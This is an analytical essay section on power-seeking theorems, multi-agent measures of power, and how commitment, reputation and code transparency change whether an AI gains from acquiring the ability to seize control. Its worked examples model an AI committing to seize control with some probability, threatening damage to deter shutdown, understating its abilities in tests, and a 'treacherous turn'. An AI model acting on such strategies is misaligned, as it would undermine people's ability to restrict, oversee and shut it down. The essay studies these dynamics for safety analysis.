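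OpenAI's Astra also went quickly from restriction to mass use. It was on sale as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about a month after OpenAI tightened its rules for the model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use had made the company stop taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. The same article describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussing a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, although EconoTimes reports that both have the Critical cybersecurity rating that helped cause the August pause.

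Customers want capable models, and so do people defending computer systems. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) for giving advanced AI to cyber defenders before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview because of the same ability that led it to withhold the model from the public. The same ability can therefore lead people to deny a model some kinds of access and grant it others.

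A power-seeking theorem's prediction depends heavily on how long a restriction lasts. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 3 at every step without some ability. If it visibly gains the ability, people restrict it for k steps, during which it gets 0, and then deploy it more widely, so that it gets 5 at every step afterward. With a discount factor of γ, gaining the ability is better whenever 5γ^k is more than 3. The AI would accept a restriction of up to four steps if γ is 0.9, and up to 50 if γ is 0.99. A patient AI should therefore accept a long restriction, and several of the theorems' strongest conclusions are about patient agents. To reverse the prediction for such an AI, people would have to make the restriction permanent, or nearly so.

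Some restrictions last. Fable 5 came back with a filter that hands some requests to a weaker model, and OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models. So wider use doesn't necessarily give a model more options. An AI whose goal was to serve as many users as possible would gain from a release with these safeguards, but an AI whose goal was to do what the filters block might gain nothing. An analyst has to include both the safeguards and the extra users in the transition function before comparing the AI's position with and without the release.

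All of this depends on developers knowing what their models can do. Anthropic admits that, late in testing Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities. A model whose tests understated its abilities could avoid restrictions that accurate results would have brought. But it would also look less useful, and customers and cyber defenders who wanted a stronger model might choose another one.

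## Measuring power when the others are players too

A power-seeking theorem can account for responses like these only if its measure of power does. An agent's POWER in a game depends on the other players' policies, so anyone who extends the definition to several agents has to assume something about those policies. A natural choice is to assume that the players' policies form a Nash equilibrium, but many games have more than one, and an agent's POWER can differ between them.

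### POWER in a Bayesian game

Stavrianos and Turner (2021) leave the choice to the analyst. They use a Bayesian game, in which players know their own goals but may be unsure of each other's:

1. Chance gives each player a type, which determines its goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is.
2. All players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each player gets a reward that depends on its own type and on everyone's actions.

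A strategy says what a player does for each type it might have. If σ is a set of strategies, one per player, then

POWER(i, σ) = the average, over player i's types, of the most that any action can earn against the others' strategies in σ

As in an MDP, this is the best the player could do, averaged over its possible goals, but it now also depends on the other players' strategies.

In the earlier game between an AI and the owner of a pool of computers, each player has only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals. The AI's POWER is 4 if the owner leaves access open and 1 if the owner restricts it. With access open, POWER is 4 even for an AI that keeps to its share and gets 3. The formula varies one player's action and holds everyone else's strategy fixed, so the owner can't respond to a change in the AI's action.

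Stavrianos and Turner prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. The players' POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Whatever a player's type, its best action earns at least as much as its actual strategy does.
2. Each player's POWER is therefore at least its expected reward.
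3. The expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c. They equal c only if every player is already doing its best for every type, which is what a Nash equilibrium means here.

Suppose a person hides a backup at one of two sites, North or South, and an AI searches one of them. If the AI finds the backup, it gets 10 and the person gets 0. Otherwise the person gets 10 and the AI gets 0.

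| Person hides it at North | AI searches North | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% of the time | 70% of the time | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, the AI always finds the backup, so the person gets nothing. The person still has POWER of 10, because hiding the backup at South would work every time. As with Ana and Ben's pizza, each POWER figure is correct if the other player's strategy stays fixed, but the two players can't both get 10. The last row shows the game's only Nash equilibrium.

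Stavrianos and Turner take this as a first case of "power-scarcity", the idea that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense, and more so as players get better at using their opportunities. One commenter found the result "pretty obvious", since better play in a constant-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected the total to be constant whatever the players did, and that at first he hadn't believed the theorem. He also valued a proof that uses the same notion of power as the single-agent results. The commenter then reread the argument, saw that POWER measures how well each player could do with everything else fixed rather than who will win, and liked the result a little more.

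The theorem's scope is a bigger problem than its obviousness. Stavrianos and Turner require the rewards to add up to c for every combination of types. If the AI's type changes and the person's doesn't, the person's reward for each outcome stays the same, so the AI's must too. Goals therefore can't vary in such a game, and averaging over them does nothing. The proof still works if the condition covers only the combinations that can occur, but in a two-player game the AI's goal can then change only if the person's changes to stay its exact opposite. Either way, the theorem assumes conflict from the start, so it doesn't show that an AI with some unrelated goal would take power from people.

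At the other extreme, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that players with identical rewards have as much total POWER as they would if each could dictate what the others do. This needs a further condition, as the earlier repair example shows. Neither the AI nor the engineer gains by switching to the better procedure alone, so while both use the old one, each has POWER of 3, not the 5 it could get by dictating the other's choice. Stavrianos later looked for a way to measure how far players' goals agree, which would help with games between the two extremes, but did not manage to connect it to POWER.

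### A human who stops learning

Harris and Suo (2022) settle the others' policies by fixing the order in which the agents learn. They describe the method and their largest experiments in *Instrumental Convergence: Scale and Physical Interactions*. A human and an AI, both simulated, move around a grid:

1. The human gets a reward function and learns the best policy for it while the AI moves at random.
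2. The experimenters freeze the human's policy. The AI gets its own reward function and learns its best response.
3. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

This gives each agent a POWER at every state s:

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

Here V_H(s) is what the human gets from state s by following its frozen policy alongside the trained AI, and V_A(s) is what the AI gets alongside the frozen human. The AI's POWER is ordinary POWER with the human treated as part of the environment. But the human's policy was optimal only while the AI moved at random, so POWER_H measures what the human gets from an outdated policy, which may be much less than the best it could get.

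The smallest grid is 3 by 3. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states, and each agent draws a separate reward between 0 and 1 for every state. When the agents have identical reward functions, they have identical POWER in every state, because they always receive the same rewards at the same time. The human's POWER is highest when both agents are in the centre, where they have the most moves. The human's POWER is also slightly higher when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914).

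When the reward functions are independent, the human's POWER is highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. The AI's POWER depends on its own position and hardly at all on the human's. Over the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.5, so a state that is good for one tends to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They also gave the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2, though they warn that this figure depends heavily on how the two cases are mixed.

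Agents with unrelated goals conflict on this grid, even though neither can block the other, because rewards are assigned to joint states. When the AI moves, the human's reward changes even if the human stays in the same cell, so almost every sampled goal includes detailed preferences about where the other agent stands. If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other on this grid, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The negative correlation therefore depends partly on which goals the experiment samples, much as POWER earlier depended on whether the state recorded other people's memories.

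The larger grid is a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states. In some runs the agents could not occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states and lets each agent get in the other's way. All these runs used independent goals, and Harris and Suo report these correlations:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

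Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because the human and the AI both lose POWER when they stand next to each other and so both do better apart. For far-sighted agents it made the conflict worse, because the maze has a dead-end corridor where the AI can trap the human. The AI's POWER was highest in the states where it could do this, and the human's was very low there. Signs of the trap appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

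The human never adapts to the trained AI in any of these experiments. Its policy depends on where the AI is standing, but treats the AI's moves as random. It doesn't learn to avoid the dead end, however often the AI traps it there. The AI therefore faces a fixed environment, so the experiments show what can happen to a person who is part of such an environment, but don't test whether the power-seeking theorems hold when the environment isn't fixed.

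The hiding game shows how much this matters. A person who learns against an AI that searches at random finds both sites equally good, and might settle on North. The AI then learns to search North. Ignoring discounting, Harris and Suo's measure gives the AI 10 and the person 0, because the person keeps using North. Stavrianos and Turner's measure gives both of them 10, because the person could switch. In equilibrium each would have 5.

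Harris and Suo justify holding the human's policy fixed by assuming that a powerful AI would learn far faster than people do. When a commenter doubted that this would hold in the short term, Harris agreed that the setup is a useful model of the limit case "but not really so in the transient case". He also conceded that the definition is of little use for analyzing a game like chess between equals, because one player's policy must always be fixed. He further conceded that it can't represent two agents who want the same thing but compete because neither is sure of the other, since the AI knows the human's policy exactly and the human never considers that a trained AI exists. Harris and Suo add that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

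### Power over a partner

Whereas POWER measures what an agent can achieve for itself, Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure what one agent could do to another. They define agent j's power over agent i as i's expected return when all agents follow their policies, minus i's expected return when j takes the action most harmful to i for one step and then goes back to its policy.

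Li and Dennis train agents to maximise their reward minus λ times the power that others hold over them, where λ sets the penalty for being vulnerable. In one example, a player earns 3 from a productive action and 2 from a safe one. Its partner can attack, which reduces the productive player's reward to 0 but doesn't affect the safe player's. The productive action gives the partner power of 3, so it is worth 3 − 3λ, and the player prefers the safe action if λ is above 1/3. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't carry over directly, because a player's payoff now depends on what its partner might have done as well as on what the partner does. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium still exists by constructing another game, in which an adversary sometimes takes control of a partner for one step.

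They tested this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks can use a shared pot nearby or private pots further away, and both get the same reward for every soup. The cooks can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot, but then the other can spoil a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use private pots, they make eight. With λ at 0.25, one of the two training methods reduced each cook's power over the other from more than 200 to about 80, while the reward fell from 105 to 94. In a second version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that carried a penalty of 100,000. The same method reduced the reward by about as much as before and almost eliminated the risk.

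These cooks avoid the shared pot because their partner could spoil the soup, even though the partner would lose as much as they would. Both miss out on a soup as a result, although neither wants to spoil one. An AI with such partners would gain if they could see that it was unable to harm them.

The measure doesn't include this response. It allows one harmful step and holds everyone's policies fixed before and after that step, so it can miss harm that takes several steps, such as gradually taking over the supply of ingredients. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

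### Helping one person at another's expense

As the first section noted, Turner and colleagues did not explain when an agent that gains power leaves others with less. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found a case where this happens to someone outside the agent's objective. They trained an AI assistant to increase one person's empowerment in a small grid that also contained a bystander. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions influence what happens next, regardless of what that person wants.

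In the main layout, the person the assistant is helping starts trapped behind a box. The assistant frees them by pushing the box aside, and the box then blocks the corridor the bystander needs. Each person earns a separate reward and both can stand on the goal at once, so they are not competing. The assistant could have helped just as much by stepping out of the way. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training.

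Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the goal and of a key that people have to reach first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't push the box across. These numbers don't indicate how common the problem is elsewhere, because the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions stayed the same. Yang and colleagues say the problem requires a bottleneck, such as a corridor only one agent can pass through at a time.

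They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In about half of the 106 layouts the bystander's empowerment rose, and in the rest it hardly changed. But the person the assistant was meant to help earned significantly less reward than before.

As in Harris and Suo's experiments, nobody responds to the trained assistant. Both people learn their policies next to an assistant that acts at random, and the experimenters freeze those policies before training the real assistant. A bystander who kept learning might leave the corridor before the box arrived. In a hospital or an office, the bystander could also complain to whoever runs the assistant.

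### Power as the ability to attain goals

Some measures from 2026 apply to Markov games, which are like MDPs except that several agents act in each state. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for an AI that is supposed to protect people's power. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability that the person would attain it by trying, discounted for delay. To measure the person's power, they suggest squaring these numbers, adding them up and taking the base-2 logarithm. Without discounting, someone who could attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, because squaring favours goals that a person can reliably attain.

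In this model, Heitzig and Potham let people adapt to what the AI has done, but not to its policy, which they can't see. This affects the model's predictions about shutdown. In one example, the AI can disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most parameter settings, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. But people in the model press each button with a fixed probability whenever they can, so they don't become more suspicious of the AI after it disables its destroy button.

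*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far this measure can differ from empowerment. In one example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One robot blocks all four goals but gives the person seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. A second robot freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they choose, which gives only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the goals and leave them with the switches.

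Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold both agents' policies fixed when they calculate a score, so this measure doesn't let anyone respond to a new ability either. But their idea of "goal revelation", the amount an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens, is useful for thinking about response to goals. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit. They apply the idea to people's goals, but it works equally well for an AI's, where it limits how far people who only watch the AI can respond to its goals.

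They also prove that an agent which reliably attains its goals must reveal them, if no course of events satisfies two goals at once. With two equally likely goals, each attained nine times in ten, watching the agent reveals at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify its goal. But the guarantee covers everything the agent does up to and including its success, so people who hope to stop an AI with the wrong goal may learn that goal only when it is too late to respond.

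### Measuring the effect of a new ability

None of these measures accounts for how other players respond when one player's options change, though an analyst can add this to Stavrianos and Turner's measure by recalculating the equilibrium after the change. For the AI that visibly gains the ability to seize control, POWER rises from 3 to 5 if people keep the same strategy, but falls to 0 in the new equilibrium. A theorem about AIs among people would have to use the new equilibrium.

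A worst-case measure would miss this loss. For example, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures a person's power as what they can guarantee against an AI adviser that sends the most harmful messages possible, so the other side responds, but only as an adversary. Measured the same way, the AI's power would be 0 both before and after it gained the ability, because people could have shut it down all along. The AI lost people's willingness to leave it running, which a worst-case measure does not include in its power even before the loss.

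Recomputing the equilibrium can give more than one value for POWER. In the repair example, the AI's POWER is 3 before it learns the better procedure and 5, 3 or 15/8 afterwards, depending on which equilibrium the two players reach. The definition alone therefore doesn't determine whether learning the procedure made the AI more powerful. The definition also covers only games in which each player acts once. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend it to games with many steps, where shutdown and resource gathering take place.

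Even with such an extension, a power-seeking theorem would need a new way to count goals, because each swap of rewards may lead to a different equilibrium if people can tell which goal an AI has.

Turner also pointed out a kind of power that the definition omits. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is sure that the other will tear off the steering wheel has to swerve, which gives the other driver an advantage that doesn't come from having more options.

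## Checking whether the AI can commit itself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed moves like tearing off the steering wheel in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise is hard to believe if the speaker will later gain by breaking it, as is a threat that would also hurt the speaker if carried out. Both become believable once the speaker visibly gives up the ability to back out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* applies this to advanced AI, where commitments could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but could also make threats more effective.

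Commitment can repair the options argument behind the power-seeking theorems. In the shutdown example, gaining the ability to seize control hurt the AI because people predicted that it would use that ability. An AI that can commit beforehand not to seize control may avoid that loss.

### Why a leader never loses from extra options

According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), a Stackelberg leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see the commitment before choosing. An announcement alone isn't enough. In the first section's game, an AI that only says it will keep to its share of the computers still does better by taking everything, so the owner restricts access anyway.

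Suppose a leader gains some extra actions, while the follower's options and the payoffs from all the old actions stay the same.

1. Before the change, the leader's best commitment was some policy π. The follower chose a best response to π, which gave the leader a payoff of v.
2. The leader can still commit to π, which never uses the new actions.
3. Each reply to π is worth as much to the follower as it was before, so the same replies are best. If the follower breaks ties as before, the leader gets v again.
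4. The leader's best commitment is the best of all its policies, including π, so it is worth at least v.

This is the same argument as for MDPs, with a follower added. The follower may know about the new actions and dislike them, but it has seen the AI's binding policy and responds to that rather than to the AI's options, so it has no reason to react to actions the policy never uses.

### Committing in the shutdown example

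Suppose that, before people decide whether to shut the AI down, it can commit to seizing control with probability p. If they leave it running, the AI gets 3(1 − p) + 5p = 3 + 2p on average. People get 3 − 8p, as before, so they are willing to leave it running if p is at most 3/8.

| | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| No ability | 3 | 3 |
| Ability, no commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Ability, commits never to seize control | 3 | 3 |
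| Ability, commits to seizing control with probability 3/8 | 3.75 | 0 |

The last row assumes that people leave the AI running when they are indifferent. If they don't, the AI can choose a probability of 0.37 and get 3.74. Either way, an AI that can commit has a reason to gain the ability openly, and people get almost nothing from leaving it running.

The AI has to commit before it knows how the random choice will turn out. If it made the random choice first and then committed to the result, people would shut it down whenever the result was to seize control, so it would get 3 only five times in eight, or 1.875 on average. Conitzer shows the value of committing to a random choice with a game in which the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixture.

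Commitment also changes the AI's POWER. In the earlier version with permanent states called Work, Off and Control, POWER was 2/3 without the ability and 1/2 with it. An AI that can commit can reach Work or Off for certain, or choose a 3/8 chance of Control and a 5/8 chance of Work. If the three rewards are again independent and uniform, its POWER with the ability is about 0.69. When the AI can commit, gaining the ability is never worse for any goal and is better for some.

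In this version, people respond to the policy they see, regardless of the goal behind it. The AI therefore chooses from the same set of outcomes under every goal, as the theorems' counting argument requires. The swaps still need checking, because swapping the rewards of Work and Control no longer gives a matching case. The AI can guarantee Work but can reach Control with a probability of at most 3/8.

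Threats can raise the AI's payoff even more. Suppose it can also commit to causing damage if people shut it down, and that this damage would lower their payoff by 6. Leaving it running lowers their payoff by 5 even if it is certain to seize control, so they leave it running and it gets 5. If the AI couldn't commit, people could ignore the threat whenever carrying it out would lower the AI's own payoff.

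#### Extra options for the follower

The proof covers only the leader's options, and extra options for the follower can still hurt the leader. Suppose people again have the option of close supervision, which gives both sides a payoff of 2. They will now leave the AI unsupervised only if 3 − 8p is at least 2, so the AI can't commit to a p above 1/8 without being supervised. Its best payoff falls from 3.75 to 3.25. The same option helps an AI that can't commit, because people would otherwise shut it down.

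The AI could end up with nothing if people have other options. If they could replace it with a cheaper system that is worth 4 to them, they would do so even if the AI committed never to seize control, because its work is worth only 3. An analyst who uses the leader's version of the options argument therefore has to check that people won't also gain new options when the AI does.

### What leadership is worth in other games

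von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that leading is an advantage in two-player games generally, provided that the leader can commit to random choices. The leader can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium. Whatever the follower sometimes does in that equilibrium is still a best response, and at least one of those responses is as good for the leader as their average. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader therefore does at least as well as in the equilibrium. Without that assumption the leader may have a range of possible payoffs, but von Stengel and Zamir prove that the range is still at least as favourable as the range from Nash equilibria. The same is true of correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player.

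This result requires random choice. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock will lose, but one who commits to choosing each move at random with equal probability gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

An AI may also be able to commit to some things but not others. For example, it might be able to commit to staying within a range of computing power but not to using an exact amount. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study leaders that can commit only partially. If the leader can commit only to one of several non-overlapping ranges that together cover all its actions, its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none.

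Finding the best commitment is also easier than one might expect. As Conitzer explains, he and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to do it with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under simple constraints:

1. Pick one of the follower's actions.
2. Find the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response.
3. Repeat this for each of the follower's actions, and keep the mixture that gives the leader most.

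In the shutdown example without supervision, the first calculation maximises 3 + 2p while keeping 3 − 8p at or above 0, and gives 3.75. The second, for the case where people shut the AI down, gives 0. This method is fast for a game written out as a table, whereas computer scientists doubt that any comparably fast method can find a Nash equilibrium. But for an AI that acts in many states, the table needs a row for every policy. With two actions in each of 30 states, it has more than a billion rows.

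Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players. The proof about extra options also becomes less secure, because several followers respond to one another as well as to the leader. If the leader commits to its old policy, the followers have the same equilibria as before, but they may settle on a different one. This is a serious limitation because developers, users and governments all respond to a deployed AI.

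### Whether others can see the commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose the AI in the shutdown example has the ability and must commit either to working or to seizing control, and people misread its choice 1% of the time. If they were sure that it would commit to working, they would dismiss any sign of the opposite as an error and leave it running. The AI would then do better by committing to seizing control. So in the only equilibrium without random choices, the AI commits to seizing control and people shut it down whatever they see.

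van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring equilibria with random choices. When the noise is small, his game always has one that is close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the shutdown example, the AI commits to working about 99.4% of the time. People leave it running if they see a commitment to work, and also about 59% of the time if they see the opposite. The AI then gets 2.99, almost the full 3.

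*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's result experimentally by varying the quality of the follower's information in four versions of a similar game. The experienced players didn't behave as Bagwell predicted. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one equilibrium outcome of the noiseless game nearly always survives a little noise. Slight noise is therefore a weak reason to dismiss commitment, although the equilibrium in which people shut the AI down also remains.

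Inspecting a commitment may also lower the observer's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small loss of this kind leaves the leader with the same payoff as if nobody could observe its commitment. In the shutdown example, the AI can do better. If inspecting its commitment lowers people's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which they inspect 40% of the time and the AI commits to seizing control 2% of the time. The AI gets 3, the same as with perfect observation. But people may also shut the AI down without inspecting because they expect it to seize control, and then committing to work doesn't help it.

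A commitment to act at random is harder to observe than a commitment to a single action. Researchers use Stackelberg models to plan security patrols. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual reason, which is that an attacker can watch the patrols many times and learn how often each route comes up. If an AI will seize control with probability 3/8, people can't learn that probability by repeated observation, because they might see it happen only once. They would have to inspect how the AI makes the choice.

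### Reputation as a substitute

An AI that can't bind itself might instead behave consistently until others expect it to continue. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all previous play. If the opponents give any positive probability to the long-lived player being a type that always takes the single action the player would most like to commit to, then a very patient player gets at least nearly the payoff from that commitment in every Nash equilibrium.

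*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof that we can apply to an AI that shares computers with a series of owners. Each owner leaves access open if the AI is more likely than not to keep to its share. Suppose the AI always keeps to its share, but the owners at first think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is the type that always does.

1. An owner restricts access only after giving the AI at most a 1/2 chance of keeping to its share.
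2. When it does so anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is the committed type.
3. Ten doublings would take that probability from 1/1,000 to more than 1, which is impossible. So at most nine owners restrict access.

The AI gets 0 from each owner who restricts access and 3 from every other owner. In the worst case, the nine restrictions all come first, and its average discounted payoff per round is 3γ⁹. That is about 2.7 if γ is 0.99 but only about 1.2 if γ is 0.9. If the AI had no reputation, every owner would restrict access and the AI would take everything, for a payoff of 1 per round. Reputation therefore substitutes for commitment best when the agent is patient, and the power-seeking theorems' strongest results concern patient agents.

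Reputation works less well in the shutdown example, even if the AI faces new people each time. If they shut it down at once, they never see whether it would have worked or seized control. An AI that would never seize control then has the same record as one that would seize it at the first chance. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can look the same.

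Shutdown may also be permanent. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024), the players' actions affect the probability that the game ends for good. This can make reputation useless to a player, even one who is very patient and whose opponents see everything it does. For example, if each restriction carries a 20% chance that the owners will retire the AI, the AI has a 13% chance of surviving nine restrictions. Luo finds two conditions that together restore the payoff from commitment. Keeping up the good behaviour has to be worthwhile despite the risk that the game ends, and opponents have to act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the player.

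The people who decide whether to shut down an AI, such as developers and regulators, usually deal with it repeatedly. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem can fail against such long-lived opponents. Wolitzky explains that these opponents may suspect that the patient player will behave well only until they trust it and then harm them. Its good behaviour before then can't rule this out. AI safety researchers have the same worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough not to.

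An AI that earns a reputation may not keep it. If others observe a patient player's actions only imperfectly, the player can profit by misbehaving occasionally, and under some conditions these lapses eventually destroy its reputation. Wolitzky adds that reputation can remain effective if the player's type occasionally changes, because opponents never become certain of that type. A developer might produce this effect by replacing one version of a model with another.

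### Who gets to lead

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, found that the player who adapts faster becomes the follower. Reacting faster than people could therefore make a very capable AI the follower rather than the leader. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. For most of the week, the filter has already adapted to the new messages, so the spammers do best by anticipating how it will react when they choose them, as a leader would. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have done something similar by logging off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares, and then logging back on.

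Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning produces the outcome in which the slower side is the Stackelberg leader. This can suit both sides. In one standard model, in which a decision-maker classifies people who want a favourable score, both sides prefer the people to lead.

In Harris and Suo's experiments, the AI is likewise the follower, because it learns its best response to a human whose policy is fixed. Extra options can also harm an AI that follows. In the shutdown example, if people lead, they can commit to shutting down any AI that is able to seize control. The AI's best response is then not to gain that ability, and both sides get 3. If the AI leads, it gets 3.75 and people get 0.

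Speed can still help an AI lead, because only a fast agent can choose whether to change its policy quickly or slowly. Zrnic and colleagues show that a decision-maker who can choose how often it updates can become either the leader or the follower. But an AI that holds its policy fixed for a while can still abandon it later, so others need a reason to think it won't.

Two AIs might also both try to commit first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that can commit to demands before they bargain over a resource. If one insists on half and the other on 70%, they can't both get what they want, and conflict may follow. They could avoid this by making conditional commitments, such as a program that accepts an equal split if the other program does too. An agent might also refuse to learn about its rival's commitments until it has made its own, so that the rival gains nothing by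 committing first. People could likewise try refusing to read an AI's commitments and shutting down anything able to seize control. If the AI knew they would do this, it would have no use for the 3/8 policy.

### Showing a commitment through code

An AI can make a commitment visible by handing its decision to a program that others can read. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this allows cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, because any other program would make the opponent defect.

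*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls early constructions of this kind brittle because they need the code to match exactly. A program called DupocBot avoids this requirement. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. No opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate.

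Real AIs usually know less about each other than this. They might be able to test another model without seeing its internal workings, or know only that it comes from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent's program instead of the program itself. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread.

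Readers also have to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. All the models predicted strategies that use randomness less accurately, which is a drawback for an AI committing to a random policy.

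Even an imperfect reader could be good enough for the people in the shutdown example. Suppose a reader is right 88% of the time, both for AIs that will seize control and for AIs that won't. People should leave running any AI it approves, unless more than about 81% of all the AIs would seize control. This assumes that the AIs don't write their code to fool the reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents through code. Those agents used tricks such as feints but didn't score much better than their opponents.

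A short program is also much easier to read than the billions of numbers that determine a language model's behaviour. But if the model can override the program, reading the program doesn't show what the model will do.

### Enforcing a commitment from outside

Others may not need to understand an AI if something outside it enforces the commitment. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a system in which an AI agent can act only through an "Airlock". The Airlock carries out each action only if the agent supplies a correct proof that the action respects an agreed contract. In their example, a travel agency's AI arranges a trip for a family. It can't spend more than 2,000 euros or send a passport to anyone except the consulate, even if someone tells it to in a malicious email.

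Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold during the task whatever the agent's goals are. The family doesn't have to trust the agency's AI, but both sides have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Someone must also write the terms precisely, which is feasible for a spending limit but much harder for "never seize control", because an AI could gain control in ways the contract's writers didn't foresee. The guarantee also fails if the AI can act outside the Airlock, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

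Outside enforcement makes a commitment credible by removing the forbidden option. In the shutdown example, an AI that can't use its ability to seize control gets 3, the same as it would without the ability. To get 3.75, it would need a contract that allowed it to seize control three times in eight, and people would be unlikely to sign that if they could insist on better terms.

States face a similar problem when a rival fears what they could do with AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Such a commitment resembles the AI's commitment never to seize control, and rivals would need to believe it even though they expect the United States to become much stronger.

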